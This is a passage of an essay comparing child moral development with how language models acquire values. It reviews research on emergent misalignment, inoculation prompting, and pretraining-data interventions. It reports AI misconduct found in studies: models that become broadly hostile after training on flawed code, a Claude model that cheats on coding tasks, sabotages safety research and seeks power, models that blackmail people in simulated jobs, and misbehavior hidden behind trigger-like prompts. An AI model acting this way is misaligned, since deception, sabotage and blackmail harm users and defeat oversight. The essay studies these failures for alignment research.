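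A more basic limit of twin studies is that they explain only differences between people, so they can't detect an influence that every child receives. If all parents in a society punished lying equally, the formulas would attribute none of the variation in honesty to parents, even if every child had learned honesty from them. Twin studies are therefore weaker evidence that parents don't matter than that ordinary differences between parents matter less than people assume.

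Even this narrower conclusion weakens the case for treating reinforcement learning as a model's childhood, which usually depends on the image of a parent correcting a child. Some of the evidence for lasting effects points to other children instead of parents. Children also correct one another, often by laughing, but accents suggest that much of the learning happens without correction. Few children set out to teach a newcomer their accent, and the newcomer picks it up by talking with people they want to resemble. Pretraining also exposes a model to how people talk, through text, but nothing in it corresponds to the newcomer's wish to belong to one group rather than another.

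## What praise, punishment and reward teach

A child who hears hundreds of thousands of approvals and prohibitions still has to work out what each one means. When a father says "good girl" as his daughter hands a toy to her cousin, she might conclude that sharing is right, or only that he is in a good mood. People who compare reinforcement learning to childhood assume that his words affect her roughly as a score affects a model, by making what she just did more likely. There is experimental evidence on whether praise works this way in people and whether scores do in language models.

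### Praise as a message

Suppose an owner wants to teach a dog to walk four steps along a path to the house, and gives it a biscuit for each step forward. A dog that takes the biscuits as hints will walk straight there, but a dog that wants as many biscuits as possible will step back and forth on the way. If each lesson ends after ten steps or when the dog reaches the house, the direct route earns 4 biscuits, while a route with 7 steps forward and 3 back also reaches the house and earns 7. The owner can remove this incentive by punishing each step back as strongly as she rewards each step forward. Every route to the house has four more forward steps than backward ones, so each would then have a net reward of 4.

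Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) used this difference in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asking 39 adults to train virtual dogs to follow such a path around a garden. They watched 24 single moves and responded to each on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. Thirty-six of them gave feedback that a reward-seeking dog could exploit by walking in circles. One loop, up the path and back to the start through the garden, gave an average net reward of 1.2, when the largest possible reward for a single move was 1.

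In later experiments, participants trained computer programs over several simulated days. In one version, the learner was Alex, a four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without tracking mud over a white carpet. Some programs chose actions to collect as much praise as possible, while others treated praise as evidence about the route the teacher wanted. Participants taught the second kind more successfully. When a praise-collecting program went in circles, participants kept praising it for the same steps. The programs that were best at collecting praise also tended to learn the whole task least well.

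The programs that treated praise as evidence used Bayesian updating to infer the teacher's aim. Suppose Alex thinks his teacher is equally likely to want him to reach the bathroom or just to stay off the carpet. He takes a step backward on the wooden floor, and his teacher scolds him. If a teacher with the first aim would scold him 90 percent of the time and a teacher with the second aim 20 percent of the time, the first aim is now 4.5 times as likely as the second. He has also learned something about the steps ahead. Real teachers give less consistent evidence. In the experiment with the dogs, one group of 15 participants rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, but another group of 16 tended to reward any step onto the path, even a backward one.

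These experiments show how adults give feedback to imaginary learners, not how real children interpret it. Ho and colleagues reason that children probably read it as a message, since parents who teach this way would otherwise mostly fail. There is some evidence on how people receive feedback. In *Punishment: Incentive or Communication?*, people expected a punishment that conveyed a message without any loss to the offender to work as well as one that imposed a loss. Older research that Ho and colleagues cite found that praise can discourage. People who thought a teacher already knew their ability took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one, presumably because a teacher who praises an easy success doesn't expect much.

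A language model can't interpret its score the way a child can interpret praise. The score normally doesn't appear in the text the model reads, so the model has no occasion to ask why the judge liked a reply. If the judge rewards a candid reply about a poem because it was short, the training step still makes the candid reply more likely, whereas a child might find out the real reason by asking.

### Rewards that weaken a motive

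Rewarding a child for something she enjoys can make her do it less, which suggests that rewards do more than strengthen the behavior they follow. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973) tested this with preschoolers who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some children a certificate with a gold seal for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. One to two weeks later, the children who had been promised the certificate spent about 9 percent of their free play time drawing, compared with 17 percent for those who had received nothing and 18 percent for those who had received it as a surprise. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2008) found that 20-month-olds who had received a small toy for helping an adult later helped less often than those who had received praise or nothing.

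Psychologists have argued over how general this effect is. Judy Cameron and David Pierce (1994) combined 96 experiments and concluded that reward doesn't reduce motivation overall, except when people expect a prize and get it just for taking part. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan (1999) combined 128 and found that rewards reduced motivation more broadly. Expected prizes lowered the time people later chose to spend on the activity, by 0.4 standard deviations when the prize was for taking part, while praise raised it by 0.33. In children, prizes tended to do more harm and praise less good. Ho and colleagues relate these findings to their own work through Deci and Ryan's distinction between rewards that seem like attempts to control people, which do harm, and rewards that show people they are doing well, which help.

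Reward can also create a liking that wasn't there. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) reviews such cases. In one experiment, children received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. One month and three months after the rewards stopped, they were still eating more of it than children who had only been served it. In another, boys aged 8 to 11 praised for giving away some of their winnings were still more generous two weeks later. These findings are compatible with those in which rewards backfired, because those rewards were for things the children already wanted to do.

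This backfiring has no direct counterpart in reinforcement learning. If a reply scores above the average of its group, the training step makes it more likely, whether or not the model would have written it anyway. Rewarding a candid model for candor can't make it less candid on the same prompts the way a certificate made children less keen to draw.

### Explanation and willing compliance

The psychologist Martin Hoffman thought that induction, his term for discipline that explains how a child's act affected someone else, was especially good at producing a conscience. An example is "You hurt her, and now she's crying." Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein (1967) compared the discipline in seventh-graders' homes with signs of conscience such as guilt after doing wrong. In middle-class families, these signs tended to be stronger in children whose mothers relied on induction and weaker in children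 whose mothers relied on force or threats. Working-class families showed little of this pattern.

According to Hoffman, a child has to be upset enough to listen but not so frightened that they think only about the punishment. The parent's explanation then directs the child's concern toward the person they hurt. Later the child remembers the idea but forgets that it came from a parent, so it feels like their own. The evidence is only correlational. Parents may explain more to children who already care about others, because those children respond to explanations.

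Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow (1994) argued that no method of discipline works equally well for every child and every misdeed. In their account, a child internalizes a parent's message by first understanding it correctly and then accepting it. Shouting at a child who runs into the road can help the child understand that the danger is serious, but it can also make the child less likely to accept the message if the child thinks the shouting was unfair. This account fits the experiments on feedback as communication, and adds that a child can fully understand a message and still reject it.

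Grazyna Kochanska's studies of mothers and young children focus on whether children accept what their parents ask of them. Kochanska distinguishes committed compliance, in which a child willingly adopts a parent's request, from situational compliance, which lasts only as long as the parent keeps prompting. In the home studies, which Ho and colleagues summarize in *Social is special*, some four- and five-year-olds kept putting toys away, or left forbidden ones alone, when their mother was out of the room. Two- and three-year-olds did so much less. Children who needed constant rewards and punishments did not internalize the rules, while mild, occasional feedback went with internalization. Kochanska thinks committed compliance grows out of a warm relationship in which mother and child respond readily to each other. Gentle discipline predicted conscience mainly in fearful toddlers, whereas a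 secure bond with the mother was a better predictor in bolder ones. The direction of cause is uncertain here too, since it is easier for a mother to be mild with a child who is easy to guide.

Ho and colleagues point out that a learner that only maximizes reward will gradually drop a behavior that is no longer rewarded, so a child's good conduct in the mother's absence suggests that the child has accepted the rule. Withdrawing the reward is a much less informative test for a model, because its parameters stop changing once its developers stop training it. A model trained to be candid will stay candid after training ends, whether or not it has accepted candor as a rule.

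### One bad habit that spreads

Emergent misalignment is striking evidence that training can teach a model more than the task it is trained on. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The user hadn't asked for the flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The model went on to give hostile, false or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to programming.

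In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the result. They created 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers. Only the copies trained on incorrect answers showed broad misconduct. Subtle errors led to slightly more of it than absurd ones, such as advising people never to see a doctor.

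They then repeated the test with reinforcement learning, using a grader that gave high scores to inaccurate replies from the reasoning model o3-mini. This model also became broadly misaligned, although it received only scores and never saw a sample answer. Turing's argument about rewards implies that scores alone probably could not have created a bad character from nothing. Wang and colleagues suggest that training draws on something the model already represents. They found a feature in GPT-4o that is associated with toxic characters and was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

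This result supports the persona selection model, but it also shows a difference between imitation and reinforcement. Wang and colleagues ran both experiments on versions of the models that had never had safety training. When the models learned by imitation, earlier safety training made little difference to how far the misconduct spread. Under reinforcement learning, the versions without safety training became much more misaligned than the safety-trained ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model's initial behavior matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own replies.

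Another comparison separates reading about bad conduct from taking part in it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced the features behind the misconduct to web documents about villains and domination. Further training on those documents didn't reliably cause broad misconduct, but training on question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did. Evidently a model can be trained on text about villains without its Assistant becoming one, at least when that training comes late and in modest amounts. The pairs were still text for the model to imitate, so the result shows that it matters who is speaking in the text, but the comparison didn't test whether scores are needed.

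Emergent misalignment is less regular than the early results suggested. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempted replication that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 openly available models, mainly the largest. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing only the format of the training data sharply reduced the effect. It also reports an attempt to correct a model trained on bad medical advice by removing an internal direction associated with misalignment. This worked when the direction came from the model itself, but made the model worse when the direction came from a model trained on flawed code. If every kind of bad training switched on the same "evil" trait, removing either direction should have helped.

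*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained to express unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, became somewhat misaligned, while training on popular tastes had no such effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model still picks up malign intent from these answers. That is possible, but if bad taste in music can signal malign intent, it is hard to predict which answers would not.

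### The same conduct, openly requested

As a control, Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same flawed code, but with requests that explained why the user wanted it, for example to teach a security class. That model showed little or no misconduct elsewhere. Since the code was the same, the spread of misconduct in the first experiment depended on what the code implied about its writer.

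MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that a Claude model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for power. When the researchers explicitly asked the model to cheat during training, the cheating no longer had these effects. In their summary of the persona selection model, Marks and colleagues compare this to a child learning to play a bully in a school play rather than learning to bully.

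Tan and colleagues turned the idea into a general method called inoculation prompting. They add a sentence asking for the unwanted trait to each training example, then leave that sentence out when they use the model. In one test, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with the added sentence "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English, still often in capitals. In another, telling the model during training that it was a malicious assistant greatly reduced the misconduct that spread from training on flawed code. A similar sentence that didn't mention the trait had no such effect.

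The arithmetic of imitation suggests why. Suppose the model chooses between a flawed and a sound answer, and a single adjustable number z sets the probability p of the flawed one, with p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training raises log p, and the rate at which log p grows with z is

1 − p

If the model gives the flawed answer a probability of 0.01, the push on z is 0.99. If the prompt asks for flaws, so that the probability is already 0.95, the push is 0.05, about a twentieth as strong. Training then changes the model less. Tan and colleagues tested this by teaching a model an invented fact about a named character. A prompt that relied on the fact worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned the fact.

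The parallel with children is closest here. A child who draws for a certificate has a reason to draw other than liking it, and Lepper and colleagues thought that children who noticed this concluded that they didn't much like drawing. A model that writes flawed code on request also has a reason other than a malicious character. In both cases, the conduct doesn't count as a sign of character because there is an outside reason for it. The parallel is inexact because the certificate reduced an interest the children already had, whereas the request only stopped a new trait from spreading. The arithmetic of 1 − p also doesn't require the model to observe itself.

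The school play comparison also makes the control look cleaner than it is. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the flawed code with the educational explanations and then asked it unrelated questions. It answered well, but misbehaved when the questions contained wording similar to the training requests. Inoculated models did the same, sometimes even when the new prompt meant the opposite of the one used in training. A child who has played a bully doesn't normally start bullying when someone mentions a theater. These models seem to have partly learned to link the conduct to a certain kind of prompt, which is different from understanding that someone had asked for it.

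Later training on good examples can similarly conceal bad conduct. Wang and colleagues restored good behavior with about 200 harmless examples. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000, and their models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when prompts resembled code. In another experiment, they mixed flawed code with ordinary helpful conversations, with code making up 20 percent of the examples. GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers to standard questions at most 2.1 percent of the time, but the rate was 31.2 percent when a prompt asked for the answer as a piece of Python text. This resembles Kochanska's situational compliance mostly in outward form. A child who behaves only while a parent is watching wants something and knows who is in the room, whereas the model responds to formatting and need not be hiding anything.

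Less of this hidden misconduct remained after inoculation when the model learned from its own answers or from answers that included reasoning. This is encouraging for reinforcement learning, where models normally train on their own answers, but Dubiński and colleagues tested only training by imitation.

### Teaching a model the reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that parallels Hoffman's claim that explanation works better than bare correction. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 simulated jobs in which it could reach its goal by unethical means, and it did so in 22 percent of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant always behaved well lowered the rate only to 15 percent.

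Next the researchers gave the model that wrote the sample answers extra instructions, for instance to think carefully about its role and to oppose deception, and deleted those instructions before training. The assistant still behaved well in every sample, but now it tended to discuss its values instead of just ignoring the unethical option. After training on these answers, Claude misbehaved about 3 percent of the time. With nearly three times as much training text, the rate fell to about 1 percent.

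The weak result from examples of good behavior alone is a problem for a simple version of the persona selection model. Suppose a decent character would pass up the unethical option 99 percent of the time and a ruthless one 90 percent. Each good example is 1.1 times as likely under the decent character, so 10,000 of them would multiply the odds by 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴¹⁴. A learner that treated every example as separate evidence about character would quickly have become almost certain that the character was decent. Claude evidently learned something much narrower, such as how to respond to one type of scenario. Perhaps reasons help because they rule out the narrower lesson, as a parent's "because it hurts her" rules out the idea that hitting is wrong only in the kitchen.

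The best evidence for this comes from a training set in which the assistant faces no temptation itself. A user describes a dilemma, such as a chance to reach a reasonable goal by getting around the rules, and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Claude did as well on the original test after training on 3 million tokens of these conversations as after 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test, and it did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. As the last step in preparing the answers, Claude rewrote them to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants the model to have. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19 percent, close to its starting level.

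It isn't certain that the reasons caused the effect. The rewritten answers may also have been clearer, warmer or more consistent, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work. Still, they could change the sample answers while keeping the model the same, which Hoffman could not do with mothers and seventh-graders. The studies of children have a different advantage, which is that the children's conduct came from years of ordinary life rather than a set of written scenarios.

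Kutasov and colleagues also encountered something like Grusec and Goodnow's distinction between understanding a message and accepting it. They trained models on documents about the constitution and worried that the models would learn to recite it without acting on it. Models that recalled more of it also behaved better, which suggests that the training did more than teach recitation. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and this gap remained in the later Claude Opus 4.5. It may mean only that the model hasn't fully connected the name to the character it plays, so it is weak evidence of anything like a child's private disagreement.

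In most of these experiments the model received the reasons as text to predict. Training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories about admirable AI systems, reduced one kind of misconduct from 65 percent to 19 percent. The model learned the constitution's contents better from the documents in their original form than from the same material presented as conversations. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used their scenarios in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards, so scores can produce some of these effects too. But a score can't contain a reason, so the nearest equivalent to a parent's explanation in current training is more text to predict. This complicates the reinforcement view, because a language model gets much of what makes human correction effective through the kind of learning that critics call watching from outside.

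## Whether dispositions from pretraining survive later training

If pretraining is a model's childhood, early material should last better than late material, post-training should be unable to install values the pretraining text lacked, and models under later pressure should drift back toward their pretrained tendencies. In 2026 researchers tested parts of all three predictions by pretraining small models from scratch and varying only some of the text.

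### Documents about AI systems

Tice and colleagues suspected that a model learns how an AI assistant behaves partly from text about AI systems, much of which describes machines that deceive people or resist being switched off. They trained one of their four models on ordinary, unfiltered text. For the second, they removed documents about AI using a list of terms such as "Skynet" and "OpenAI", which flagged 9.3 percent of the web documents. They trained the other two on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AI systems, which made up about 1 percent of the total. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

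The synthetic documents imitated news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and film summaries. In one test scenario, an AI system designs its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. A document about this scenario reports which option the AI chose and why it rejected the other. Tice and colleagues generated nearly 15 million documents from 2,671 of their test questions. They generated none from the remaining 1,503, so those questions test whether an effect extends to situations the documents didn't cover.

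This table gives the share of misaligned choices on the 2,671 questions. The last column shows the same models after identical post-training, with a prompt describing each as "a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

| Pretraining text | After pretraining | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 34% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 28% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 21% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 9% |

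The effect of the good examples outlasted post-training. After pretraining, the model trained on them was 36 percentage points better than the ordinary model. After post-training, it was still 22 to 29 points better across four prompts. On the 1,503 questions without documents, its rate after pretraining was 6 percent, compared with 40 percent for the ordinary model, so it hadn't simply memorized the scenarios.

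However, the model seems to have learned something fairly narrow from the good examples. In a separate test, Tice and colleagues added public-domain fiction rewritten to include an admirable AI character, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and this worked much less well. The models' scores on standard personality traits, such as agreeableness, barely differed. Their scores for darker traits, such as narcissism, differed after pretraining, but post-training removed most of that difference. The good examples may have taught the model to expect AI systems to choose the trustworthy option in dilemmas about power and deception, more than they improved its character in general.

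Most of the improvement is also possible without such documents. Tice and colleagues gave the same test to the finished Olmo 3 7B, which was trained on more than ten times as much text and had more extensive post-training. With the same prompt, it chose the misaligned option 13 percent of the time.

The result hardest to reconcile with the pretraining view is that the model pretrained with bad examples was better than the ordinary model after post-training. As expected, the bad examples had made it somewhat worse after pretraining. The difference after post-training is clearest on the questions without documents, where both models chose the misaligned option 40 percent of the time after pretraining. Identical post-training reduced this to 31 percent for the ordinary model and about 15 percent for the model with bad examples.

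If pretraining resembles a model's inherited nature, as Andrej Karpathy's comparison with evolution suggests, two models that behave alike after pretraining may still respond differently to the same later training, as they did in Tice and colleagues' study. The documents about AI behaving badly had a lasting effect, but it was to make the model improve more readily in later training, the opposite of what they described. Tice and colleagues cite Li and colleagues, who argue that a model that has seen more bad conduct represents it more distinctly, which gives post-training a clearer target. The documents also discuss the good option, if only to explain why the AI rejected it.

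### First-person reflections

Minder and colleagues, including Roland Aydin, tried something closer to Aydin's proposal for raising a model from the first token. They inserted short first-person comments, all in the voice of the same speaker, into otherwise unchanged web documents. For example, a comment objecting to exploiting people who trust you might interrupt a page that explains how to cheat an elderly relative. Another language model wrote the comments, following a written constitution. Each comment comes after a marker that later introduces the assistant's turn in conversations.

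The comments appear in about 51 million documents, or 10 percent of the total. The researchers chose every document that a classifier rated as harmful and an equal amount of harmless text, so that the first-person comments wouldn't appear only where something was wrong. The comments average 53 tokens and make up about half a percent of the training text.

One model's training data included the comments from the first token onward. Another model trained on the same text without comments, which appeared only in midtraining. Exactly the same tokens contributed to both models' parameter updates, so the models differed only in when the comments appeared. All models then trained on the same 300,000 sample conversations, in which the replies also expressed the constitution's values in the first person.

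The main test used dilemmas that the training had not covered. In one, an AI system discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can keep taking the drug. For models with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of pretraining, the early comments reduced risky choices by about 4 percentage points more than the late ones. With 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, the difference was 19 points. The difference between early comments and no comments was almost the same, at 18 points, so the late comments had almost no effect on this test.

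The larger early model also ranked truthfulness and justice first among 16 values, while the model with late comments and the models without any ranked learning and creativity first. This looks more like a change in character than the results of Tice and colleagues do. But there are only two scales to compare, and they differ in both model size and amount of text, so it's hard to say whether the advantage would keep growing in the much larger models that companies release.

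The early advantage on the dilemmas also depended on post-training. When Minder and colleagues used the same questions in post-training but kept the original answers from public datasets, the values from pretraining no longer showed up in the model's choices. They call the missing step persona binding, in which post-training attaches the assistant to the character the model learned earlier. The result fits the persona selection model, but it fits the comparison with childhood less well, because people's upbringing usually shows even when their later teachers don't talk like their parents.

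Writing the comments in the first person seems to matter too. At the smaller scale, third-person comments did little better than no comments on a test of whether the model follows the constitution. This is some evidence that a model learns more about how its assistant should behave when the text presents the speaker as the assistant, although someone other than the assistant wrote that text, as with Aydin's scripted dialogues.

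### The disagreement over timing

The early comments worked much better than the late ones in the experiment by Minder and colleagues. Tice and colleagues found little advantage in starting early. They trained further models that met the synthetic documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens of training after that. Misaligned choices on the 2,671 questions were as follows, with the same prompt as before in the columns for post-training:

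| When the examples came | Good, after pretraining | Good, after post-training | Bad, after pretraining | Bad, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9% | 9% | 51% | 21% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 14% | 67% | 42% |
| Extra stage at the end | 1% | 9% | 74% | 43% |

The ordinary model ended at 34 percent. Adding good examples only in midtraining therefore gave about four-fifths of the benefit of including them throughout training, and adding them in the extra stage gave essentially all of it. These two models were each trained on about 500 million tokens of synthetic documents, compared with 5.5 billion for the models given them throughout.

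The results for bad examples are stranger. The model that saw them throughout training ended with a misaligned choice rate of 21 percent, compared with 42 percent for the model that saw them only in midtraining. The two models differed mainly in the 5 billion tokens of bad examples that the first saw before midtraining, so those earlier examples seem to have halved the rate. If bad conduct simply gave post-training a clearer target, late examples should have helped too, but they did harm. Tice and colleagues also couldn't explain why the model with early bad examples made fewer misaligned choices at the start of midtraining, while it was still reading about badly behaved AI systems. Their budget didn't allow them to repeat the runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

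The idea that early material matters more goes back to an older experiment. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with only 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens and compared five ways of using automatic scores for the training text. The best method kept offensive sentences in the text but put a "good" or "bad" marker before every sentence. When the model then wrote from the "good" marker, a classifier gave its output an average toxicity of 0.0011, against 0.0141 for ordinary pretraining. Models trained with markers only in the last 1.6 billion or 330 million tokens remained much more toxic. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) reports that when prompts tried to provoke offensive text, markers throughout training also always beat markers in the last 330 million tokens, and usually beat markers in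 the last 1.6 billion.

That comparison mixes timing with amount, because the model given markers from the start was trained on ten times as many marked tokens as the one given them only in the last 330 million. Tice and colleagues' comparison has the same problem, but their much larger amount of early material gave so little advantage that amount can hardly explain the result. Minder and colleagues have the cleanest comparison because they held the amount constant.

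Model size probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Minder and colleagues found that the early advantage grew with scale, and the models in the other study were larger and trained on slightly more text, so they should have shown a bigger advantage.

Post-training is a more likely explanation. Minder and colleagues saw the early advantage on the dilemmas only when the post-training replies matched the voice of the comments. Tice and colleagues used a standard public mix of conversations without such a match, which may have hidden any early advantage. An easy test would be to post-train their early and late models on conversations in which the assistant talks like the AI systems in the good documents.

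How close the test is to the training material probably matters as well. Tice and colleagues trained models on documents about dilemmas involving AI systems, then tested them on very similar dilemmas. Expectations about such dilemmas may be easy to add at any time, while changing how a model ranks truthfulness against creativity in unfamiliar cases may take longer. In one test by Minder and colleagues, too, late comments protected the model at least as well as early ones against attempts to trick it into answering harmful requests.

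Minder and colleagues suggest that such timing effects might resemble critical periods in vision. If surgeons remove a baby's cataract too late, for example, the child may never see well with that eye, no matter how much the child uses it afterwards. Their own result on the dilemmas fits this pattern, since the same comments had no effect when they came late. Similarly, *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work by Maini and colleagues and by Sam and colleagues in which post-training did not easily remove what models had picked up in pretraining. But Tice and colleagues' good examples worked about as well in the extra stage at the end as they did throughout, so any critical period doesn't apply to everything people would call a disposition.

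### What post-training can add

Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining." They varied the share of safety examples in their post-training from 0 to 60 percent. This barely changed how well the models followed the constitution or handled the dilemmas, and the models with early comments did better at every share. In another test, they deleted every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with early comments still cited that article about a fifth as often as it otherwise would have, while a model without the comments never did.

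The second test is weaker than it looks because a model that has never read an article can't cite it, however good its values are. Post-training also presumably gave the ordinary model something it lacked by teaching it to cite the articles that remained in the examples, since the researchers measured citations against the rate with a full set of examples.

The conclusion also rests on one modest kind of post-training, imitating 300,000 short conversations. Kutasov and colleagues achieved much more by post-training Claude on answers that included the reasons for them. However, Claude's pretraining text must have contained many examples of people reasoning about ethics in that way, so this result doesn't show that post-training can create a value from nothing.

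Researchers could settle whether dispositions from pretraining survive later training by removing every trace of a value from the pretraining text and then trying to teach the model that value. The filtered model of Tice and colleagues comes closest to this experiment. Its pretraining text contained very little about AI systems, and its answers to personality questions were close to chance, probably because it had learned little about how an AI system would answer. Post-training reduced its misaligned choices only from 31 to 28 percent. But the safety examples in that post-training mostly concerned users who ask for dangerous or toxic material and hardly covered AI systems that deceive people or seek power, so the small improvement doesn't show that better examples would have failed.

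### Whether models drift back

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models have a built-in tendency, which they call elasticity, to return to what they learned in pretraining. Their theory starts from the fact that predicting text is equivalent to compressing it, because a good predictor needs only a short code for the text it expects. They treat a model as a compressor with limited capacity for all its training data. When the model is trained on new data, its accuracy falls mainly on the smaller datasets, because this reduces overall accuracy less.

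They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, and the weaker spring stretches further. For a large dataset 1 and a small dataset 2, the relation is:

size of 1 × change in fit to 1 = size of 2 × change in fit to 2

Here the change in fit is how much further the model's probabilities move from those of the dataset. Tice and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens before post-training and on about 4 billion tokens of sample conversations during it. According to the formula, a little further training should therefore move the models about 140 times as far from the conversations as from the pretraining text.

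Even if the formula is right, it resembles Bayesian updating in giving no special importance to what comes first. The theory treats all the training data as one pool, so the effects of pretraining would last only because it uses so much data, and the comparison with childhood would be weak.

To test whether language models resist moving away from pretraining, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on sample answers and saved copies along the way. They then trained later copies on the output of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the output of later ones. Training later copies on earlier output gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by very little (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). They took this as a sign that the models do resist. Another possible reason is that a less trained copy writes text that is easier to predict.

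In the other experiment, they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe replies or positive film reviews, and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the safe or positive examples performed better at first, but their performance then fell faster before leveling off. The effect was stronger in larger models, and in copies of one model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens than in copies pretrained on 2 trillion. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) connects this reversion mainly to training examples that conflict strongly with what the aligned model would have written.

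These experiments don't clearly separate drift from ordinary learning. The later training examples were unsafe or negative, so a model trained on them would become less safe whatever it had been like after pretraining. Training on unrelated examples is a better test of drift.

Tice and colleagues tested this by training their post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. Post-training had made the ordinary model and the model with bad examples behave better than they did after pretraining, while the model with good examples had become slightly worse when it had no special prompt. After the extra training, the models generally stayed at the level they had reached by the end of post-training, and none moved noticeably back toward its pretraining level. This is strong evidence against the idea that post-training has only a superficial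 effect that any further training would undo.

Minder and colleagues found that after 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching, all their models followed the constitution less well and handled the dilemmas worse, but the models with early comments kept their lead. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the earlier post-training prevented most of the decline. The chemistry training also left the models unable to answer with a single letter, so the researchers had to change how they scored the answers, and part of the decline may reflect trouble with the answer format. Refusals were much more fragile than values. The same training raised the success rate of one set of harmful requests from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent.

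### Compassion for animals

A value that ordinary post-training barely addresses should be the easiest to preserve, since later training doesn't work against it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, chose compassion for animals partly for this reason. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents in which institutions report that considering animal welfare leads to better results. For comparison, they trained another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. A different language model then graded both copies' answers to 26 questions on topics such as farming, urban planning and unfamiliar species.

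| Further training on ordinary conversations | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 40% |
| 2,500 examples | 48% | 42% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

At first, training on the documents made the model much more compassionate than training on the answers did, but the advantage had vanished after 5,000 examples unrelated to animals. The comparison was uneven, because the documents supplied 5.1 million relevant tokens and the answers only 0.19 million. Oddly, the unrelated training made the copy trained on answers more compassionate. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect this comes from differences in format between the two kinds of conversation.

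Training on documents that never mentioned people also made the model more compassionate toward people than training on documents about urban density did, and this difference remained after further training on conversations. A general concern for others may have lasted longer than the specific concern for animals.

This loss seems to conflict with the results of Tice and colleagues, where the effect of good examples survived much more post-training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training may explain the difference, because they added the documents to a model that had already learned to be an assistant. But supervised fine-tuning also greatly reduced compassion in their experiment that started from a base model. The amount of material is a more likely explanation. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used 5 million tokens, a hundredth of the smallest dose that Tice and colleagues used,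 and there may be a threshold below which a few thousand ordinary conversations can remove a value.

Kutasov and colleagues describe a kind of reversion to pretrained behavior that requires no further training. They considered several reasons why Claude models had blackmailed people in simulated jobs, including whether some reward had accidentally encouraged it. They concluded that safety training had left a gap, because almost all of it consisted of chat, whereas in the simulated jobs Claude used tools and acted on its own. The model seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and done what AI characters in such stories tend to do. As evidence, they found that Claude misbehaved considerably more when the scenario gave the AI a different name. Training it on 14 million tokens of stories about admirable AI systems reduced the misconduct, though the stories weren't about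 blackmail.

If that is right, pretraining still determines what a model does in situations that post-training hasn't covered. This is a weaker claim than the prediction that models drift back, and it fits the evidence better. The unrelated training that Tice and colleagues gave their models didn't remove what post-training had taught, so the earlier tendencies didn't return.

### Later reinforcement learning

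Neither Tice and colleagues nor Minder and colleagues followed pretraining with reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs, so their results don't cover the stage that critics of the pretraining view consider most like childhood.

Dispositions from pretraining may survive reinforcement learning better than they survive supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own replies, so its behavior tends to stay close to where it started. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* cites Shenfeld and colleagues, who derived this tendency mathematically, and Lai and colleagues, who found that it reduces forgetting over a series of later tasks. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that supervised fine-tuning eroded their model's compassion for animals, while reinforcement learning with scores from another model didn't. However, those scores measured general helpfulness, so the training didn't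 reward the model for becoming less compassionate.

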